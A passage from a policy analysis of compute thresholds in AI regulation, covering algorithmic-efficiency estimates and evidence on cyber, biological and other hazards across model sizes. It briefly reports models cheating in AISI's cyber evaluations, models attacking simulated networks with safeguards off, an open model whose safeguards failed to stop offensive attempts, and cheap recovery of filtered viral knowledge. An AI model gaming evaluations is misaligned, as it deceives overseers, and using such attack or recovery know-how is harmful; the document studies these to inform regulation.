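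As before, L is loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while t is time in years. The rates a and b describe how quickly each parameter and each token becomes more useful, and the other constants come from the fit. Because compute is proportional to P × D, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by half about every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The true halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months (the 95% confidence interval), which corresponds to yearly gains of between 6.3 and 1.8 times. This estimate covers only pre-training and includes better data as well as better algorithms. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula and kept one in which improvements help equally at every scale. Versions in which the exponents α and β differed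 or changed over time predicted the data nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine from the historical data whether large runs gain more than small ones.

A more direct method is to pick a level of capability and find the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute by release date. The median fall in compute across these lines was 16-fold a year. A mean that Scher weighted by judgement was about 60-fold, a halving every two months. Overall, Scher expects a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

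Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly others can cheaply reproduce a capability once someone has reached it, including by distillation and reasoning training. This is the more useful quantity for a legal threshold, because a regulator needs to know how soon a capability first seen above the threshold could appear below it.

Other comparisons of recent models also give fast rates. Using their capability index, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 6 times a year in their main analysis, while direct observation gave estimates from 2 to 400 times. Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or three to four times a year. Among major developers' models that reached a low score (15% after correcting for guesses), the smallest took a fiftieth of the compute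 of the first. Even spread over the sample's full two and a half years, that is a reduction of almost five times a year. When they included small developers, the total reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

### Why these estimates are unreliable

The direct method depends on very few models at each level, so a single release can change the estimate. Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the capability index, points out in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released a month apart with a fivefold difference in training compute, which alone would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, over a year.

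The rate also depends on the level of capability chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute needed to train an image-recognition model to 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, near the best results of the time, it halved every 20 days. An average over many easier capabilities could therefore badly mislead a regulator concerned with one dangerous capability.

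The statistical approach has a different weakness. The 2024 formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose the size of their runs partly based on the quality of their methods. Suppose a developer with better methods can beat its rivals with a small run, while the rivals compensate with much larger ones. Large runs will then look less effective than they are, and the analysis will overstate how much of the improvement came with the passage of time.

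Whitfill makes a first-pass estimate of this error. The formula calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by the effect of scale. Experiments that held methods fixed put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but the 2024 study's fit put it at about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the study overstated the rate about ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen its halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

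Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The bias can also make the analysis understate progress, if the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better methods went with larger or smaller datasets. The objection applies to almost every estimate drawn from past models.

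In the review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own study. His best guess is still 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One reason is that the results of different methods are all consistent with rapid progress. Another is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Judging by how GPT models improve with compute, that difference implies progress of two to five times a year. Ho also lowers his estimate slightly because developers may tune models to benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than usefulness.

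### Controlled experiments

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or how the model represents word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than half. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it began to replace in 2017.

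When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes at once, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains together had given 21.7 times, evidently because some improvements fix the same weakness and their benefits overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76 times, compared with the roughly 22,000 times implied by the 2024 study over the same decade or so.

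Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes and fitted the scaling law L = E + a × C^(−α) to each. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

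They found one other important change of this kind, which came in 2022 when DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the balance between model size and training data. Until then, many developers followed advice from OpenAI researchers that led them to make models too large for the amount of training data. The mistake wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total gain since 2012 was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

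The weakest part of the estimate is its extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. According to the review for Epoch AI, the largest used about 10^18 FLOP and those on LSTMs less than 10^17, while the first version of the paper projected the results to 10^23. That version reported a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times per year. The revised paper cuts the total to about a sixth of that, but the total still depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. Varying that gap by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, even when the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in each of these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

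*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) varied the training data, which the component experiments did not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset. They trained different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Between the first year and the last, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is again well below the product of the separate gains.

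Patel and Han do not think their result refutes faster estimates. Their runs were too small to benefit from techniques that keep very large runs stable, and did not include synthetic data or post-training. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a larger, messier dataset.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives a similarly low estimate for algorithms alone. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have saved less than a factor of ten. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes attributes about 6-fold to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold reduction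 means the cost fell by a factor of 1.9 a year, and he credits the largest part of it to better data. He calls this breakdown a rough guess, and the model is very weak by current standards.

### Where observation and experiment clash

The table applies the formula to each estimate. The last column shows how much compute a training run in October 2026 would need to match a 10^26 FLOP run made with the methods of October 2023.

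| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Matching compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical fit, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical fit to the capability index | 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
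| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 10^23 |
| Scher, median | Lowest-compute models, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted mean | Same | 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row shows that the highest rate cannot hold steady, because a single A100 chip at peak speed could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in less than three weeks. The compute needed may have fallen 60-fold for a time at some levels of capability, but that rate is a poor basis for a three-year forecast.

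Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The experiments isolate particular changes to pre-training. Observational studies capture everything that makes a finished model better, including synthetic data, distillation and reasoning training, for which the developer may have spent the compute on another model. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data, though he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. The distinction matters little to a regulator that counts only the compute used to train the final model, because a more capable model has appeared below the threshold whatever the source of the improvement.

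The measured rate of improvement also depends on which design the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the design. Compared with LSTMs, its models seem to become about 63% more efficient each year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. Compared with ordinary Transformers, its models are always twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero.

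For this reason, the historical rate does not apply directly to a threshold set in 2023. Developers of leading language models had already adopted Transformers and the Chinchilla correction by then, so neither change can much reduce the compute needed today to match the capabilities of 2023. Scher's data show that the compute needed still fell quickly from 2023 to 2025, although the findings of Gundlach and colleagues might suggest that the 10^26 threshold would become outdated slowly. Better data, distillation and reasoning training are more likely explanations for the fall than those two changes. Ho similarly notes in the review for Epoch AI that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

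Some researchers are reassured that independent methods give similar results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates and finds that the 2024 study's rate for training is close to the rate at which running a model of fixed quality gets cheaper, after allowing for better hardware. Byrnes thinks this agreement is a coincidence. He attributes the 2024 figure mostly to the growing advantage of Transformers, and the fall in running costs to developers distilling their best models into small ones.

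The evidence supports a gain in training efficiency of at least 2 times a year for the capabilities that matter to a threshold, and probably several times that since 2023. The experiments that give lower figures leave out distillation and post-training, both of which a developer can use to stay below a threshold. The higher figures come from benchmark records that a few unusual models can distort. Nobody has measured the rate precisely enough to justify writing it into law as a fixed number.

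### Two opposite drifts

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even as the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate in two ways. Each year, more capable models appear below it, so it misses more of them. More models also exceed it, so a law that at first covered only frontier developers, or none, eventually covers developers well behind the leaders.

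Efficiency gains and the growth of the largest training runs call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed to train a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5. To keep the 10^26 FLOP threshold at the same capability as in October 2023, lawmakers would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by October 2026. To keep it at the same ratio to the largest runs, they would have to raise it to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 3,400 times higher than the lowered threshold.

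The right correction depends on whether lawmakers want to catch models that reach a fixed level of danger or to monitor the most advanced models. If they want to catch a fixed level of danger, growing training budgets don't justify raising the threshold, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is, if anything, more capable than the one lawmakers had in mind in 2023. The law covers the newer model needlessly only if the capability they had in mind turns out not to be dangerous, or if the developer used the compute badly. A law meant to monitor the most advanced models can cover a model needlessly once others have overtaken it.

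Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers the strictest form of the absolute case, in which governments ban training above a threshold and monitor large groups of AI chips to enforce the ban. Using estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, he argues that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If progress continued long enough, training a dangerous model might take only one consumer graphics card, and control through compute would become infeasible. Present laws are much less strict, but a reporting duty also stops covering dangerous models once they can be trained with less compute than its threshold.

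The compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly if training runs stopped growing, because some algorithmic gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of the Gundlach results to compare a world in which compute grows with one in which it stays at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 7 months with growth and about every 13 months without it. Almost all of the progress without growth comes from the switch to Transformers. A hard cap on training compute would therefore remain effective for longer than the usual estimates suggest.

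The EU and American laws impose no such cap. Large developers can keep increasing the size of their training runs as long as they meet their duties, and can then use distillation to transfer what the resulting models have learned to other models. The slower rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the thresholds in these laws will become outdated.

### Why large developers may gain more

When an improvement works better at larger scale, developers with more compute gain more from the same published method. The exponents from the Transformer experiments suggest that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a developer training with 10^26 FLOP would gain about 35 times as much from switching to the Transformer as one training with 10^22. That figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, so only the direction of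 the effect is reliable.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms made training at 10^16 FLOP perhaps 20 times more efficient. Over a decade, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, with computing power doubling about every two years, would give a 32-fold gain. Better algorithms made training at the frontier thousands of times more efficient. A small developer may also overlook a valuable method because its benefit looks modest in the small tests the developer can afford.

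*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, and models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the developer's training compute. Under these assumptions, a developer that stops increasing its compute eventually gains nothing from further algorithmic improvements.

The gains from newer methods may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, although Gundlach and colleagues had treated it as a constant factor of two. Reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because a developer can reward a model for solving problems only if it already solves some by itself. Nobody has yet measured this dependence as cleanly as the gains in pre-training.

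Mertens and colleagues, however, found that compute requirements fell most below the frontier, where developers learned to produce modest capabilities with very small models. They also found weak evidence that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently. Better data seems to help small models most. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data improved results when compute was limited but worsened them when it was plentiful.

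These findings are compatible if large developers gain most when they extend the frontier and small developers gain most when they reproduce existing capabilities. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute behind the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over their sample, far more than the gains they attribute to shared progress or to any one developer's methods. They doubt that a developer can keep the lead without superior access to computing power. They also expect cheaper models to spread existing capabilities more widely, including to people who would misuse them.

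## Tests for dangerous capabilities in large and small models

Government institutes and private companies now test models directly for some of the few abilities that lawmakers fear. General capability scores do not show whether these abilities increase with compute. In cyber security, the leading closed models have a clear advantage on the hardest tasks, but cheaper open-weight models catch up within months. In biology, how dangerous a model is depends heavily on its training data, and the specialised tools that worry experts took little compute to train relative to the thresholds.

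### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial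 control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its two successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

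AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, and the simulated company had no security team to respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More generally, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason for caution. But tests by the security company Irregular support AISI's results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on hard challenges using real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

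As with general scores, outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from larger training runs. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos's jump fits the earlier trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to increase model size. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, training compute should predict this hazard about as well as it predicts general capability. But part of the hazard also depends on how much compute people use to run the model. AISI found that letting models use more compute during a test changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

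### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker needs to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the software do something its owner never authorised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both skills and found a large improvement only in developing exploits.

Epoch AI's cyber index combined about fifteen benchmarks for this review, mostly of exploit development. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

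The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic was giving selected organisations up to $100 million in usage credits to search their software, and this extra spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos is mainly better at judging which ones are real and serious.

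Whether older models could largely match Mythos matters for compute thresholds because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos on the grounds that its abilities were new. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that this argument would be much weaker if they could. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding bugs, tested the idea on small models. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities, including one model with only 3.6 billion active parameters.

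OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold and less than a three-hundredth of the US threshold.

Critics objected that AISLE had made the task too easy by giving the models the relevant piece of code, whereas Mythos had to search for it. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the models flagged the flaw in all 18 tests where it was present, but also reported false positives in 12 of the 18 where it was absent.

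The false alarms matter more in a real search, where most code is sound. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model with these error rates would flag all 10, plus two-thirds of the other 990:

10 ÷ (10 + 660) ≈ 1.5%

Someone would have to check 670 warnings to find the 10 real flaws. A model that can also write exploits has an advantage here, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

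AISLE replied with a second experiment, *System Over Model*, in which a simple program passed entire codebases to small models. Models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, and the same program found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These results largely resolve the complaint about isolated code. They are less reassuring about false alarms, since scanning a whole codebase gives an unreliable model many more chances to raise them.

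Small models have shown much less ability to turn flaws into serious attacks, and even a very large open-weight model did poorly. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

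### Attacks that need only cheap models

Criminals do not always need the most capable model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

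The price of running a model may matter more than its peak capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. V4-Pro is less capable at cyberattacks, but someone looking for any badly defended organisation among thousands may prefer the 70 attempts. A threshold that covers only the most expensive training runs does little to prevent such attacks.

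The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, so its report cannot show how much of the rise would have happened without open models. The total effect on security is also unclear. In early November, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

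### General and specialised models in biology

Biosecurity researchers have usually divided the risk between two kinds of model. General language models "raise the floor" by making dangerous knowledge easier for novices to use, while specialised biological models such as AlphaFold "raise the ceiling" on what experts can do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes this division and argues that it is breaking down. Specialised models learn patterns in DNA or protein sequences, much as language models learn patterns in text, and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

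These models are much smaller than frontier language models because their developers train them mostly on biological data. The 10^23 threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 was therefore only a thousandth of the general one. The order contained no explanation of the exact figure, but the reason for a lower one is clear from Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens:

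6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2 would have been far above the biological threshold but below every general threshold. The duties in the EU Act and the state laws apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover a model that can only analyse proteins, however much compute it used.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI-enabled biological tools for misuse potential in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the category of greatest concern, and 8 of those 13 were fully open. These ratings are expert judgments of what a tool might contribute to misuse, which are weaker evidence than a demonstration of harm.

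For general models, the most direct evidence comes from trials with people. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, success was estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely with the models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent both with no benefit and with more than double the chance of success.

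Language models help novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were about four times as accurate on such problems with language models as with the internet alone. The difference is probably due partly to manual skill, because a model can explain a laboratory procedure without making a beginner good at it. Both trials used models from 2025, which are weak by current standards. Neither compared a group using a large model with a group using a small one, so they cannot show whether the help grows with training compute.

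General models are also beginning to acquire the skills of specialised ones. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether models given the start of little-studied bacterial proteins could predict the next amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed no sign of the skill. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences. Predicting bacterial proteins isn't dangerous in itself, but the result shows that developers' choice of data can give one leading model a specialised skill that another lacks.

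AI agents that write software could weaken the division further. Righetti and colleagues warn that such agents could help people modify biological tools or build harmful ones. AISI has created a test of whether agents can rebuild published tools from limited information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that success would make withholding details a less effective way for developers to prevent misuse. Training compute would then understate the hazard of a general model, because the model could build a specialised tool with capabilities it lacks itself.

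### Removing dangerous data

Developers can separate the effect of a model's data from that of its compute by removing dangerous material from the training data. They train two models of the same size with the same number of operations, but leave the material out of one. Any difference in hazard must then come from the data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on about 315 billion tokens. Some were trained on the full dataset and others on versions without viral proteins. The researchers compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

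Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation on viral tests by 0.124 and left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect of scale is even more relevant to thresholds. More compute made the models better at predicting the behaviour of viruses, but the gain was nearly three times as large when the training data included viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data and by 0.071 without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

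A threshold based on compute or the amount of data would treat the filtered and unfiltered models alike. The content of the data is a better guide to hazard here, although an imperfect one. Most of the loss in predictive performance from removing viral proteins was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The removal had almost no effect on predictions for the influenza family.

Leaving proteins out of the training data was cheap to reverse. By the standard formula, the largest model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Restoring its performance with further training on the missing proteins took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than half a percent of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold in the EU's rule on modified models. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at under $80, though a user would still need the right data and some technical skill.

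Filtering has similar strengths and weaknesses in language models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. This reduced the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to a baseline of random guessing, and they found no loss of useful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text on dual-use biology resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. This is far more resistance than safeguards added after training usually provide, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that overcoming it would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset is available.

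Evo 2's developers trained the model without data on the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. According to Scale AI, research with Princeton University and others found that harmful knowledge may persist in models filtered this way, and that common techniques can recover it.

A regulator would therefore learn more by asking what data a model was trained on, such as whether a biological model's data included dangerous human viruses, than by asking how large the dataset was. But for an open-weight model, the answer is only sure to hold on the day of release. After that, anyone who has the missing data can train the model on it for less than the price of a meal for two in an expensive restaurant.

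### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a dangerous capability stays with developers who can monitor its use. AISI measured this lag in cyber security by matching each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it reached only the level of Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. For open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

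A gap of a few months makes a substantial difference in cyber ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a frontier model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those a model 4 to 7 months behind it can handle.

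The size of the gap also depends on the milestone used to measure it. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 averaged by the five-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly finds that the remaining gap is less in basic cyber knowledge than in sustaining a long operation despite setbacks.

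Distillation may help explain this pattern. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the weak cyber results fit the accusation. If distillation passes on general ability more readily than hazardous skills, open models will catch up more slowly on tests of hazardous skills than on general tests.

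An open-weight model may exceed the compute thresholds. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to Forkast (2026). If it were trained on 30 trillion tokens, for example, its pre-training would exceed the European threshold if more than about 56 billion parameters were active for each token, and the American threshold if more than about 560 billion were. DeepSeek V4-Pro is more clearly below the American threshold. With 49 billion active parameters, its pre-training would reach 10^26 FLOP only after 340 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Yet on AISI's short tasks, it matched the best closed model from five months earlier.

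Models that run on a single consumer graphics card are slightly further behind. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that such models matched the frontier's general benchmark scores after 6 to 12 months. The cyber tests above include no comparable measurement. Models this small may be worse at long attacks than their general scores suggest, although AISLE's experiments show that they can already help find flaws.

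### What a few months are worth

A threshold that covers only the leading models can still give warning of what cheaper models will soon be able to do. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

How much that time helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. Software companies can use a few months well. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026, according to Martin. The time helps organisations much less if they leave old weaknesses unrepaired, and these are the weaknesses the NCSC describes attackers exploiting. In biology, developing a vaccine or tightening controls on synthetic DNA usually takes much longer than half a year, so a warning of the same length gives less protection.

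The law must also require developers to give the warning early enough. The EU's early notification rule adds the months of training and testing to the time between the warning and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent. California requires a transparency report only when the developer deploys the model, and by then an open-weight equivalent could be four months away.

A compute threshold is therefore useful for early warning in cyber security even if it misses every model that catches up later. It cannot control the capability once those models have it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its safeguards may offer little protection even before someone removes them. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The warning period could also shrink. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will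 reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Harms that do not depend on compute

Some of the most common harms from AI need very little training compute. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, reported using about 150,000 hours on A100 chips to train the original version. Even if every chip had run at peak speed, the total would be 1.7 × 10^23 operations, about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold and a six-hundredth of the American one.

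People have since adapted such models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 model variants for making images of identifiable people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. The targets were overwhelmingly women. A compute threshold low enough to cover these models would also cover very many harmless ones.

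Fraud requires believable messages, voices or images, and small models can produce all of these. Larger models may write more persuasively, but other factors seem to matter more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues expect both methods to matter more than increasing model size. The experiments were about political opinions, so they apply to fraud only by analogy.

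The threshold laws do not remedy these harms, which usually affect one victim at a time and fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. But because these harms exist, compute cannot serve as a measure of AI risk in general. The table compares how closely compute tracks each hazard, based on current evidence.

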